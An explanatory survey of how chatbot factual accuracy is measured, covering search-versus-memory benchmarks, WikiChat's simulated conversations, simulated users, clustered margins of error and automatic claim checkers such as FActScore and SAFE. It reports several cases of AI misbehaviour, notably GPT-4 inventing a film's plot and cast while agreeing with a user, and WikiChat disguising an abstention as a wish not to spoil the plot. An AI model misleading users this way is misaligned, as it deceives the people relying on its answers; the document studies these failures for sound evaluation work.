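| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 22.2% | 1.4% | 83.8% | 11.8% | 4.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2% | 34.9% | 1.9% | 63.9% | 23.5% | 12.6% |
| GPT-5 | 55.7% | 31.0% | 13.3% | 77.7% | 13.2% | 9.1% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 30.5% | 55.5% | 14.0% | 73.2% | 9.9% | 16.9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0% | 16.4% | 67.6% | 67.9% | 9.6% | 22.5% |

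The "wrong" columns include every reply that was neither right nor an abstention, so the closed-book column includes a few replies that the judge could not classify. GPT-5 mini had the lowest closed-book accuracy of the five models and also the fewest wrong answers, because it abstained on two thirds of the questions.

With search, the five models score much closer together. But the two sets contain different questions, so the difference in scores does not measure how much search helps. Gemini 2.5 Pro scores almost the same on both sets, which could mean that it searched badly or that its search questions were harder. Measuring the effect of search would require asking the same questions with and without it.

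### Reference answers with dates

An evaluator testing recent facts first has to know what is recent for a given model. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) asked closed-book models 1,713 questions about news from 2021 to 2025, roughly seven for each week, and looked for dates at which scores fell. The answers had to be unpredictable, such as the name of the man shot outside a New York hotel on 4 December 2024.

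Developers' declared training cutoffs were an imperfect guide to what models knew. Claude Sonnet 4's scores fell on events from February 2023 onwards, almost two years before its declared cutoff. Models also differed in how often they refused questions about later events. xAI's Grok 4 refused 77% of these questions, up from 6.5% for earlier events. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b refused only 32% of questions on events after September 2023 and averaged 0.19 points out of 2, so most of the answers it gave were wrong.

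A wrong answer about a recent fact may be outdated or invented. To separate the two, *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) uses Wikidata's dated records of who held which post. Asked who coaches the football club Paris Saint-Germain in 2026, Llama 2 named Thomas Tuchel, a former coach. A name that appears nowhere in the club's record would count as invented, although the record may have gaps. The study covers only six small, older models, but its marking method would work for newer ones.

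FreshQA, which Tu Vu and colleagues introduced in 2023, sorts questions by how quickly their answers change, and its makers update the reference answers. It also includes questions with false premises, and a chatbot earns credit on these only by pointing out the false premise. If the Harbour Cup took place only once, in 1994, a chatbot asked who won in 1996 should say that there was no cup that year.

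Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, tested models on 49 FreshQA questions that have fast-changing answers and need several steps. Their prompt told the model which year to answer for, so that words like "current" had a fixed meaning. GPT-5.4 got 69.4% right from memory and 85.7% with search. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 42.9% to 79.6%, and the much smaller Qwen3-8B from 26.5% to 34.7%. Both conditions used the same questions, so the gains are easier to interpret than those in the FACTS suite, though each question is worth about two percentage points.

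The closed-book scores look high for recent facts because many of the facts weren't recent for these models. Sixteen of the 49 questions concern 2024 or earlier, and GPT-5.4's declared cutoff is the end of August 2025. Some reference answers were also out of date. Hu and colleagues reviewed the failures on a larger set that included these questions and found that changing facts accounted for 86% of the errors in the reference answers.

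### Search results that models do not read

Walters, Chen and Toni (*Retrieved but Not Read*, 2026) tested models in October 2026 on 225 facts that had changed after 16 February 2026, the latest declared cutoff among the models. The facts included 62 changes to drug labels, 52 company finance facts, 47 moves of athletes between clubs and 43 deaths. They used about 120 unchanged facts as controls.

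The researchers first tested GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models, using its own web search. For each of 223 facts, they then gave Luna and six open-weight configurations the same ten stored search results, which always included a page with the current answer. Each prompt stated the date. Some prompts asked an open question, and others asked whether a current or outdated claim was accurate.

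Without search, Luna gave a definite answer to 103 open questions and got 24 right. With its own search, it answered 201 and got 188 right (93.5%). These accuracy figures exclude abstentions. With the stored results, gpt-oss-20b was right on 95.4% of the questions it answered and GLM-5.3-Flash on 94.4%, but gpt-oss-20b answered fewer questions. Of all 223 facts, gpt-oss-20b got 165 right (about 74%) and GLM-5.3-Flash got 201 right (about 90%).

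Models often answered from search-result snippets without opening any page. Luna did this in 53.6% of its live searches. When Luna checked whether Alex Chriss was the head of PayPal, it searched once, opened no pages and wrongly answered yes. Enrique Lores had taken over five months earlier.

| What the model did with the stored results | Outdated answers |
|---|---|
| Opened no page | 87 of 1,366 (6.4%) |
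| Opened a page but did not cite it | 17 of 990 (1.7%) |
| Opened a page and cited it | 8 of 632 (1.3%) |

This table combines models and types of question, so it can't prove that skipping pages caused the mistakes. For example, Qwen3-8B opened the fewest pages and also had the lowest accuracy on open questions. A smaller experiment gives better evidence. When Gemma 4 31B had to pick a page from the search results, it accepted 14 of 50 outdated claims about athletes' clubs, and it opened no page in any of those 14 cases. When the researchers put the athlete's Wikipedia page directly into the prompt, Gemma accepted none, but Qwen3-8B still accepted 8 of 49, down from 16.

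The study also divided the judging carefully between a program, a model and people. The program marked whatever it could by fixed rules, and the model judge handled some of the remaining cases. The model judge could approve a citation but not reject it, and had to support its verdict with an exact quotation from the page. People made every negative decision that needed judgement. They marked 4,108 of the more than 30,000 replies by hand. In a blind check of 194 answers that the model judge had passed, a person agreed with the verdict on 181.

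### Conflicting dated documents

The other October study, by Hu and colleagues, combined the 49 FreshQA questions with 95 time-sensitive questions from two harder sets, for a total of 144. GPT-5.4 scored best, answering 70.1% correctly with search and 48.6% without it. The researchers report only accuracy, which doesn't distinguish wrong answers from abstentions.

They traced each failure by checking whether the search had found the necessary evidence, then running the model again with only the correct documents. If it now succeeded, they put the other search results back and ran it once more. If it failed only then, the other documents had caused the error. Human reviewers largely agreed with the automatic diagnoses (kappa of 0.93 over 94 cases).

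Among the reviewed failures, 88.9% of GPT-5.4's and all of Gemini 3.1 Pro's involved a mistake in using the evidence. Only 27.8% and 23.1%, respectively, involved a failure to find it, and a single case could involve both. These results hold only for the search tools in that comparison. When GPT-5.4 used Tavily or DuckDuckGo instead of OpenAI's own search tool, its accuracy fell to 41.0% and 36.1%, respectively, below its score with no search.

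The researchers then fixed the documents for all 144 questions and varied what accompanied the correct ones.

| Documents in the prompt | GPT-5.4 mini | Qwen3.8 27B | GLM-4.7 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct documents only | 70.8% | 70.1% | 64.2% |
| With outdated documents | 64.6% | 63.9% | 56.8% |
| With outdated and off-target documents | 55.6% | 61.8% | 51.4% |
| With redated and invented documents added | 43.1% | 43.1% | 34.8% |
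| Same documents, web addresses hidden | 34.0% | 34.7% | 28.6% |

Off-target documents answer a slightly different question, such as one about the United States when the original is about the world. Many were newer than the correct document, so picking the latest one did not work. Redated documents contain old information under a new date. The mixtures had a similar total number and length of documents, so the extra errors probably came from the kind of document rather than the amount of text.

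The models relied heavily on labels such as web addresses. Swapping the web addresses of correct and misleading documents without changing their text cut accuracy by 23.6 points. Asking GPT-5.4 mini to assess each document before answering raised its score on the mixture with redated and invented documents from 43.1% to 57.6%.

The researchers chose the misleading documents to be difficult, and some of the invented ones came from made-up sites with suspicious names, so these percentages don't estimate how often chatbots fail on the open web. Neither October study groups its subjects by popularity, so the results don't show how search-enabled models handle facts that are both recent and rare.

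### One short answer at a time

A model that answers short questions accurately may still miss an error in a brief list of facts. Walters and colleagues also gave models a few lines about a subject, one of them outdated, and asked whether the information was accurate. With search, gpt-oss-20b missed the outdated line in 33 of 147 cases (22.4%), although it answered 95.4% of open questions correctly. The required answer format also matters. In a closed-book check, Luna accepted false claims 17.5 percentage points less often when it had to end with a fixed answer line than when it could write freely.

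A conversation differs even more from these conditions, because the chatbot chooses which facts to mention and the user's next question may build on an earlier mistake. None of these question sets includes a follow-up question.

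## Simulated conversations in which people judge each claim

In 2023, Semnani and colleagues at Stanford University tested chatbots in whole conversations, with follow-up questions. They wanted to know how much their chatbot, WikiChat, improved on a language model alone. WikiChat looks up Wikipedia passages on whatever the user brings up. It also gets a draft reply from a language model, checks each claim in the draft against Wikipedia and drops those without support. Existing conversation tests were unsuitable because crowdworkers had chosen familiar subjects for them, and the models had already seen every subject in one such test, Wizard of Wikipedia, during training.

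Lam and Semnani describe two further obstacles in their lecture about the project, *Improving and Evaluation of ChatBots*. People don't know rare topics, so they can't easily hold a conversation about them. Conversations with two chatbots also diverge after the first reply, which makes the chatbots hard to compare. The group therefore used hybrid judging, in which a language model plays the user and people judge the facts.

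### Sixty topics and a simulated user

The researchers picked 20 head and 20 tail topics from Wikipedia by page views, and 20 recent topics by edit counts. One tail topic was the Last Tycoon Stakes, a horse race. The researchers also tried using article creation dates to find recent topics, but many new articles are about old subjects. They removed violent or explicit topics by hand and made sure the rest covered a range of fields, so the 60 topics aren't a random sample.

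GPT-4 played the user. To mimic a curious person who knows little about the subject, the researchers gave it the article's title and first sentence. They told it to ask interesting follow-up questions, to draw on its "life experiences", and never to volunteer information or correct the chatbot's mistakes. They stopped each conversation after ten messages, five from each side, but told GPT-4 to continue for 15 because it would start saying goodbye too early if given a limit of ten.

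Seven chatbots each held all 60 conversations. Three were versions of WikiChat, built on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small LLaMA model from Meta. Three more were the same language models answering without looking anything up. The seventh was Atlas, an older system trained to answer from retrieved passages.

Simulated users are fast and cheap, and a prompt can set their topic. GPT-4, which played the users, was also a fairly realistic novice on recent topics because its training data didn't cover events in 2023. It was a less realistic novice on popular ("head") topics because its training data covered far more than the person it was playing would know.

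The simulated user could also change the subject. A conversation about a 2023 tennis final might turn to a player's earlier career, which GPT-4's training data covered. Semnani and colleagues say that GPT-4's score on recent topics would have been much lower if the user had stayed on topic. The labels head, tail and recent therefore describe the topic a conversation started with, and some claims in each group belong in another.

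### Three verdicts on every claim

GPT-4 split the replies into 5,974 claims, much as FActScore does with biographies. For each claim, a search program found five passages in a copy of the English Wikipedia from 28 April 2023. Three crowdworkers independently judged each claim after reading the user's last message, the reply and the passages, and the majority verdict was used.

The researchers' recheck of "not enough information" verdicts mattered because the searchable copy left out tables and information boxes, where sports results often appear. They did not recheck "supported" verdicts in the same way, so the recheck could raise a chatbot's score but not lower it. GPT-4's score could rise more than WikiChat's because GPT-4 had many more unsupported claims.

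Semnani and colleagues used people for this step because the automatic checkers of the time made too many mistakes. The best one in the FActScore study was wrong on 13% of claims.

To qualify, crowdworkers had to read instructions with eight examples, do seven practice tasks and score 90% on a test of 22 tasks. One of the researchers occasionally audited their work and added examples and test items. Workers earned $0.20 per verdict, or about $12 an hour. Three verdicts on every claim would have cost about $3,600 and taken 300 hours.

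A minute is little time to read five passages of up to 120 words each, or as many as 600 words in total. Many workers probably stopped when they found a line that matched the claim. That is a reasonable way to confirm a true claim, but workers who did this could easily miss that one passage contradicted another.

The paper reports no measure of agreement, such as kappa, for these verdicts, although the factual score depends entirely on them. If each worker were right 90% of the time and their mistakes were independent, a majority of three would be right about 97% of the time. But three people reading the same passages are likely to make mistakes on the same ones, so the real figure could be lower.

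### Style scores from GPT-4

GPT-4 alone judged the style of the replies, rating them from 1 to 5 for relevance, informativeness, naturalness and lack of repetition. Semnani and colleagues cite earlier research in which language models matched expert opinion on such qualities better than other automatic measures did. Two of them also rated 50 replies to check this.

| Kappa between | Relevant | Informative | Natural | Not repetitive |
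|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author 1 and author 2 | 0.41 | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Author 1 and GPT-4 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.38 |
| Author 2 and GPT-4 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.41 |

They conclude that GPT-4 agreed with an author about as well as the authors agreed with each other. That is true on average, but the authors did not agree closely with each other. Their kappa on naturalness was only 0.28, and GPT-4's kappa with the first author was 0.11.

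GPT-4 also gave a yes-or-no verdict on whether each reply was up to date and used the right tense. It passed 97% of its own replies on recent topics, while crowdworkers found support for fewer than half of the claims in them. Both results can be right in a narrow sense, since a chatbot can invent a sports score and still put it in the past tense. But the 97% is almost useless as a measure of whether a chatbot has the news right.

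The same group later had more trouble with model judges. Lam and Semnani report that automatic judging of a chatbot built to persuade people did not match human judging and led to wrong conclusions, because the models favoured their own persuasion. The group went back to human judges for that project.

### Scores on head, tail and recent topics

The factual score is factual precision, with Wikipedia as the evidence.

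| Chatbot, 2023 | Head | Tail | Recent | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiChat with GPT-4 | 98.8% | 94.6% | 98.5% | 97.3% |
| GPT-4 | 94.9% | 56.0% | 47.5% | 66.1% |
| WikiChat with GPT-3.5 | 97.1% | 82.2% | 88.2% | 89.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 91.9% | 50.0% | 42.3% | 61.4% |
| WikiChat with LLaMA | 95.2% | 87.1% | 90.9% | 91.1% |
| LLaMA | 83.9% | 21.2% | 17.7% | 40.9% |
| Atlas | 90.6% | 86.5% | 89.4% | 88.8% |

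WikiChat's factual accuracy was higher than GPT-4's by 3.9 percentage points on head topics, 38.6 on tail topics and 51.0 on recent topics. All of these models are long out of date, and many chatbots now search the web.

The last column is the plain average of the three topic groups. For GPT-4, that is (94.9 + 56.0 + 47.5) ÷ 3 = 66.1%. Counting every claim equally would have given about 68%, because GPT-4 made more claims on head topics.

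A different mix of topics changes the picture completely. Suppose 90% of the claims came from head topics and 5% from each of the other groups:

0.90 × 94.9 + 0.05 × 56.0 + 0.05 × 47.5 = 90.6

GPT-4 would have scored about 91% and WikiChat about 99%. The gap would have shrunk from 31 points to 8 with no change to either chatbot. Equal weights make sense in a test designed to expose weak spots, but the resulting 66.1% is not an estimate of how often GPT-4 was right in everyday use in 2023.

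### Forty people with their own questions

Semnani and colleagues also recruited 40 people in the United States to chat about a recent topic of their choice. They randomly assigned each person to WikiChat with GPT-4 or to GPT-4 alone, without telling them which. Participants sent five messages and rated every reply from 1 to 5.

WikiChat's factual precision was 97.9% and GPT-4's was 42.9%, but their ratings were much closer, at 3.8 and 3.4. Of the ten participants who complained about GPT-4, six found it vague and only four objected to false or outdated statements. Six WikiChat users complained that it hadn't directly answered some requests, but it had correctly held back because Wikipedia didn't contain the information.

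One participant asked GPT-4 about *Reality*, a 2023 HBO film about a whistleblower. GPT-4 described a thriller set in a virtual-reality game. When the participant mentioned hearing something about a whistleblower, GPT-4 agreed and put the whistleblower inside the game. It then added Tom Holland and Rami Malek to the cast. The participant replied that they loved both actors and asked what else Malek had been in.

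Conversations like this are a good reason not to use participants' satisfaction as a measure of accuracy.

Lam and Semnani treat the study as a check on the simulated conversations, and its scores are close to the simulated ones for recent topics (98.5% and 47.5%). However, the participants chose their own topics and nobody chatted about a tail topic, so there is no human comparison for the group where simulated users are most needed.

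### Wikipedia as source and answer key

WikiChat takes its facts from Wikipedia, and the judges also checked claims against Wikipedia. Any mistake that WikiChat copies from an article therefore counts as correct, while a true claim from GPT-4 counts as an error if it isn't in Wikipedia.

Semnani and colleagues say they assume that English Wikipedia is factual. Members of the group later tested that assumption in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025). They drew 700 facts at random from a 2024 copy of Wikipedia. A language model with a search tool flagged 44 that seemed to conflict with something else in Wikipedia, and people confirmed 23 of them. Therefore, at least an estimated 3.3% of Wikipedia's facts contradict another one, give or take 1.7 points.

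An error rate of that size is too small to explain WikiChat's lead on tail or recent topics, but it is about the same as the 2.7% of claims on which WikiChat failed. WikiChat's score of 97.3% is a good measure of how faithfully it repeats Wikipedia, and a slightly worse measure of how often it is right.

The penalty on GPT-4 is harder to estimate, because the paper doesn't separate claims that Wikipedia contradicted from claims it didn't mention. The penalty was probably small on recent topics, since GPT-4 had no other source of information about the events, but it could be larger on tail topics. Checking a sample of GPT-4's unsupported claims against the open web would have given a rough estimate.

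### Simulated users who know too much

In one published conversation, the simulated user asked GPT-4 about the men's singles final at the 2023 Australian Open. GPT-4 answered that "Player A" had beaten "Player B". The user said it thought the players were Novak Djokovic and Stefanos Tsitsipas, and GPT-4 replied that Djokovic had won. GPT-4 then gave the wrong score, the user corrected it, and GPT-4 apologized and repeated the correct score.

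The user had broken the rules against volunteering information and correcting mistakes. The scoring method could therefore credit GPT-4 with facts the user had just given it. This helps the closed-book chatbot and makes WikiChat's lead look smaller than it should. Semnani and colleagues point out the corrections in this conversation but don't say how common they were.

Newer models still behave this way. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, took real conversations with ChatGPT and compared the user's next message with one written by a simulated user at the same point. In some conversations, the chatbot had endorsed a user's view that a model judge considered wrong. Real users objected to 12% of these endorsements, while a simulator based on OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna objected to 58%, often disputing the opinion of the user it was simulating. When the view was correct,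 the figures were 7% and 16%.

Huang also told the simulator to use only what the user had shown they knew. On a smaller set of conversations, this cut the rate at which it objected to wrong endorsements from 57% to 41%, still far above the human rate. Model judges did all the labelling, and two of them agreed only moderately on which positions were correct (kappa of 0.52), so the exact percentages are uncertain. Two Claude models reacted to being contradicted more like real users did, but they also objected more when the chatbot was wrong.

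Telling a model to be ignorant generally doesn't work well. Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, asked six models to take a reading test as a typical Norwegian ten- or eleven-year-old who might not always answer correctly. Real pupils got 69% right, while the models got 96% to 99%, and the more capable models generally matched the children less closely. Limiting how much of the text a model could retain narrowed the gap more than telling it to act young.

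Asking the simulated user what it knows isn't a reliable check either. *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?* (2026) uses the term "knowledge leakage" for cases where facts the described person couldn't know affect the simulated answer. Its simulated users denied knowing real items in all 96 questions where the prompt had told them they had never heard of the item. According to the study, such denials prove little because they come from the same simulation that is being checked.

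Other recent work has found simulated users too easy to deal with. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), 451 people and 31 simulators did the same kinds of customer-service tasks with an AI system. The simulators were more cooperative and less ambiguous than the people, and the system succeeded more often with them. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that success rates on retail tasks varied by up to nine points depending on which model played the user. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) compared simulated conversations with 1,000 real ones and concluded that the lack of friction in the simulated ones could make evaluations too optimistic.

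Most of these studies measure whether a task was completed rather than whether claims were true, but a factual test has the same weakness if its simulated user corrects errors that real people, like the person who asked about *Reality*, would accept. Evaluators can reduce this problem by reading a sample of the conversations and leaving out any claim the user made first.

### Abstentions that cost nothing

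WikiChat found nothing relevant in Wikipedia for 19% of its replies on tail topics and 18% on recent ones, compared with 1% on head topics. Its makers had programmed it to admit this, and the admissions didn't affect its factual precision.

On tail topics, WikiChat averaged 3.1 claims per reply, of which about 2.9 had support, while GPT-4 averaged 2.6, of which about 1.5 had support. WikiChat's lead in accuracy therefore doesn't come from making fewer claims. Atlas is a better example of how a chatbot can score well by making few claims. It scored 86.5% on tail topics, compared with 56.0% for GPT-4, but it made so few that only about 1.1 per reply had support.

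Some abstentions were also hard to recognise. A user asked about the ethical dilemmas in the film *M3GAN*, and WikiChat had no information. The last stage of the program rewrites "Sorry, I'm not sure" to suit the conversation, and here the rewritten reply was that the film raises ethical questions about AI but that WikiChat didn't want to spoil the plot. A judge looking for false claims would probably pass this reply, even though it misleads the user about why WikiChat didn't answer.

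*VISTA* (Lewis, Perrault and colleagues, 2025) uses separate labels for abstentions, opinions, contradicted claims and claims without evidence. It checks each claim against both the earlier conversation and outside sources. An evaluator can use such labels to report how often a chatbot abstained as well as how often it was right.

### The margin of error with twenty topics

GPT-4 made about 260 claims on tail topics. If they were independent of one another, the standard error of its 56% score would be:

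√(0.56 × 0.44 ÷ 260) = 0.031

Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of error of about 6 points either way.

But the claims came from only 20 conversations, with about 13 in each. A model whose training data didn't cover the Last Tycoon Stakes will probably get most of its claims about the race wrong, so an evaluator learns much less from the thirteenth claim than from the first. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains that the usual standard error formula is misleading when test questions come in related groups, and recommends clustered standard errors instead.

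Survey researchers use a correction called the design effect, which the statistician Leslie Kish defined and *GYROval* (2026) applies to tests of language models:

design effect = 1 + ρ × (claims per topic − 1)

Here ρ (rho) measures how alike the verdicts within a topic are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than any other verdicts and 1 if they are identical. The margin of error grows by a factor of the square root of the design effect. Semnani and colleagues don't report ρ, so the values below are assumptions.

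| Assumed ρ | Design effect | Equivalent number of independent claims | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 260 | ±6.0 points |
| 0.1 | 2.2 | 118 | ±8.9 points |
| 0.2 | 3.4 | 76 | ±11.1 points |
| 0.5 | 7.0 | 37 | ±16.0 points |

If ρ is 0.2, GPT-4's precision on tail topics could plausibly be between 45% and 67%. An evaluator would have to estimate ρ or the clustered error from the data, and 20 topics are too few to do that well. *GYROval* cites a common minimum of about 50 clusters, below which the standard methods tend to understate the uncertainty. For small clustered tests, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) favours a Bayesian model that represents the clusters directly.

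WikiChat's lead over GPT-4 on tail topics exceeds the margin of error even if ρ is 1. GPT-4's own scores on tail and recent topics differ by 8.5 points, which is within the margin of about 9 points that applies if ρ is 0. It is therefore unclear from this test whether GPT-4 did worse on new subjects or on obscure ones.

More topics would have narrowed the margin more than longer conversations would. With ρ at 0.2, doubling the claims per topic would cut it only from 11.1 to 10.5 points, while doubling the topics would cut it to 7.9. Either change would give the crowdworkers the same number of claims to judge.

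### Conversation tests since 2025

Later tests have changed both who asks the questions and who judges the answers. In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) went back to real users, who worked with a chatbot to answer questions from a standard multiple-choice exam. OpenAI's GPT-4o beat a small Llama model by 25 points when the models answered alone, but by less than ten when people used them. After the researchers trained a simulated user on some of the conversations, its predictions of how accurate people would be on new questions correlated much better with the real results. The questions covered mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, so the study doesn't show how well a simulator would do on rare or recent facts.

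*KnowMT-Bench* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the simulated user with fixed series of two to five questions on medicine, finance or law, which people reviewed and rewrote. Every chatbot gets the same questions, so none can pick up extra facts from the user. A model judge scores only the last answer, comparing it with a list of facts that a good answer must include. The test can therefore measure what a chatbot leaves out, which the WikiChat study couldn't.

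Most models were less accurate on the final question after a conversation than when they answered it alone. The researchers attribute this mainly to mistakes in the models' own earlier replies. Giving the models documents to draw on reversed the decline. A person could follow up on a surprising answer, but fixed questions don't allow this.

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) also used a simulated user, but on harder subjects. Its conversations started from 950 questions about law, medicine, research papers and programming. A language model wrote two follow-up questions for each, and the chatbots had to cite sources. Outside programming, a model judge searched the web and read the cited sources in full, including PDFs. A claim failed if its source didn't exist or didn't support it.

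| Model, early 2026 | Failed closed-book | Failed with search |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 53.8% | 38.2% |

These rates aren't comparable with WikiChat's, since a true claim with a bad citation fails here. For programming, where citations are rare, the judge failed a whole reply if it contained invented code. With search, most of the remaining failures on research questions occurred because the chatbot cited a real source that didn't support what it said about that source.

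In the three subjects with citations, errors became more frequent in later replies. Between 3% and 20% of the false references in a chatbot's first reply reappeared in later ones. In programming, errors became less frequent because the follow-up questions tended to be narrower.

Fan and colleagues also asked short questions about obscure artworks and research papers, some real and some invented. The models abstained more often on the invented items and gave false answers more often about the real ones. The researchers suspect that slight coverage in the training data encourages models to guess. A test that measures abstention only with invented subjects could therefore make a chatbot look more cautious than it is on obscure real topics.

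To keep costs down, the judge marked five randomly chosen claims from each reply, which also stops long replies from dominating the score. Fan and colleagues hope this sampling also reduces the advantage of saying little, but it can't reduce it much, because a chatbot that sticks to safe claims will have safe claims in the sample.

Two postgraduates checked the model judge on about 120 claims from ten replies about research papers. This took around ten hours, or five minutes a claim, compared with one minute for WikiChat's crowdworkers. The two agreed with each other on whether a source supported a claim in 92.5% of cases, and the model judge agreed with their joint verdict in 87.9%. Readers can therefore compare the judge's agreement rate with the postgraduates' own, which the WikiChat paper doesn't allow, but only on a small sample from one subject.

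Larger studies rely on model judges even more. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) extracted 466,769 claims from chatbots' messages to real people, had a model rate them, and hired two professional fact-checkers for 198 of the messages. Three human verdicts on each claim would have cost about $280,000 at the crowdworkers' 2023 rate. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reused the study's procedure and gives a correlation of 0.84 between the human and model ratings of accuracy. It leaves conversations without a checkable claim out of the accuracy score, so a chatbot still isn't penalized for saying nothing factual.

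## Automatic claim checkers compared with crowdworkers

An automatic claim checker does the work that crowdworkers did for WikiChat. It looks up evidence for each claim and gives a verdict, and it usually splits the answer into claims too. Evaluators still need people to learn how far they can trust it. The same checker can look excellent or rather poor, depending on whether evaluators compare its total scores or its individual verdicts with people's.

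### FActScore's human verdicts

Many current checkers follow the design of FActScore. Min and colleagues had human annotators do the whole evaluation before automating any of it. As topics, they chose 183 people with Wikipedia pages, from four world regions and five levels of fame. They measured fame by views of the person's page or mentions in Wikipedia, whichever was higher. The least famous group had counts below 100, and the most famous had 100,000 or more.

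Three systems then wrote a biography of each person. InstructGPT and ChatGPT answered from memory, and Perplexity AI searched the web. InstructGPT split the biographies into claims, which the paper calls "atomic facts", and people corrected the list. Freelance fact-checkers marked each claim as supported, not supported or irrelevant, using only English Wikipedia. They had passed a two-hour test and earned $15 to $25 an hour. Two fact-checkers judged each claim in a tenth of the material, and they agreed on about 91% of those claims.

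InstructGPT's factual precision was 42.5%, ChatGPT's 58.3% and Perplexity AI's 71.5%. ChatGPT's precision fell from 80% on the most famous people to 16% on the most obscure. Perplexity AI's fell by half, although it could search and everyone on the list had a Wikipedia page. Claims late in a biography were wrong more often than early ones. Biographies tend to open with well-documented facts such as nationality, and a later claim may build on an earlier mistake. The systems tested in this 2023 study are long out of date, but researchers still use its human verdicts to test new checkers.

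### Accurate totals from inaccurate verdicts

Min and colleagues' automatic checker fetches five passages from the person's Wikipedia page and asks a language model whether the claim is true or false. In one variant, the claim must also pass a second test, which hides each word in turn and estimates from Wikipedia text how likely that word is.

| Judge | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | Perplexity AI |
|---|---|---|---|
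| People | 42.5% | 58.3% | 71.5% |
| Small LLaMA model with passages and the word test | 41.1% | 58.7% | 61.6% |
| ChatGPT with passages | 47.6% | 65.1% | 72.3% |
| ChatGPT without passages | 82.1% | 90.1% | 74.8% |

The last row gives a good reason not to let a judge work from memory. Judging that way, ChatGPT accepted 90% of the claims in biographies it had written, while people found support for 58%.

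Min and colleagues report an error of less than two percentage points when they choose the best variant of their checker for each system. The LLaMA variant's score is ten points too low on Perplexity AI but very close on the other two systems. The variant that uses ChatGPT with passages is close only on Perplexity AI. An evaluator with a new chatbot and no human verdicts can't know which variant is more accurate, so Min and colleagues recommend running both and reporting how well their results correlate.

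A small error in the total also says little about the single verdicts. The 13% error rate that put WikiChat's makers off automatic checking applies to single claims. Suppose a chatbot makes 100 true claims and 100 false ones, and the checker gets 13 of each wrong:

- It passes 87 of the true claims and rejects 13.
- It rejects 87 of the false claims and passes 13.

The checker passed 87 true claims and 13 false ones, so its estimate of factual precision is 100 out of 200, or 50%. This estimate is correct, despite 26 misjudged claims, only because the checker rejected as many true claims as it passed false ones. With 180 true claims and 20 false ones, the same error rates would give an estimate of about 80% instead of the correct 90%.

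In the FActScore study, ChatGPT with passages was better than the LLaMA variant at identifying unsupported claims. But its totals were less accurate for two of the three systems, because most of its mistakes were accepting claims it should have rejected, while the LLaMA variant's errors cancelled out more evenly. The LLaMA variant may therefore be the better choice for ranking chatbots, but ChatGPT with passages is better for finding which sentences to delete.

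### SAFE and F1@K

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Long-form factuality in large language models*, replaced Wikipedia with Google Search. Their checker, SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), comes from Google DeepMind. It uses a language model in four steps:

1. It splits the reply into claims.
2. It rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone.
3. It drops claims that have no bearing on the user's question.
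4. It sends a series of queries to Google, then marks the claim as supported or not supported by the results.

Checking claims with live search takes a lot of computing. *EAVer* counts up to 13 calls for one claim: two to rewrite it and check its relevance, five to write queries, five to search and one for the verdict. But a live search can find evidence about recent events that a stored copy of Wikipedia lacks.

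Wei and colleagues also had GPT-4 write LongFact, a set of 2,280 prompts that ask for long answers on 38 subjects. They describe the prompts as "specific and niche", but two of their three examples are the International Monetary Fund and the Antarctic Treaty. Results on LongFact are therefore weak evidence of how accurate chatbots are on rare topics.

They score the answers with F1@K, a measure Amatya and colleagues later used. It is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. K is the number of supported claims a user would want, and recall is the number of supported claims divided by K, up to a maximum of 1. An answer with no supported claims scores 0. For example, an answer with 40 supported and 10 unsupported claims has a precision of 80%, while a longer one with 90 supported and 60 unsupported has a precision of 60%.

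| | Precision | F1@40 | F1@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter answer | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Longer answer | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

The shorter answer scores higher when K, the number of facts the user wants, is 40, and the longer one scores higher when K is 100. Wei and colleagues found that their ranking of models became stable once K was large enough. But a large K favours long answers, even though few users need 100 facts about the Harbour Cup.

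### SAFE against the freelancers

Wei and colleagues ran SAFE on 16,011 claims from the FActScore biographies and compared its verdicts with the human ones. The verdicts matched on 72.0% of claims. In a random sample of 100 disagreements, SAFE was right in 76 cases, the human verdict in roughly 19, and neither in about five. SAFE also cost less than a twentieth as much as the human checking.

If every verdict that SAFE and the people agreed on was correct, their accuracy would be:

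SAFE: 72 + 28 × 0.76 = 93%

people: 72 + 28 × 0.19 = 77%

The sample of 100 has a 95% margin of error of about 8 points, so SAFE could have been right in 68% to 84% of all disagreements. That puts its overall accuracy between 91% and 96%. Sampling error therefore does not explain SAFE's lead over the human verdicts.

The bigger uncertainty is in the 72% of verdicts on which SAFE and the crowdworkers agreed. A program and a person can make the same mistake, for example by both accepting a plausible claim about someone with a similar name. If one in ten of the agreed verdicts were wrong, SAFE's accuracy would fall to 86% and the crowdworkers' to 70%. The gap would stay at 16 points, because shared mistakes lower both figures equally. The comparison is therefore better evidence that SAFE outperformed these crowdworkers than of how accurate SAFE is.

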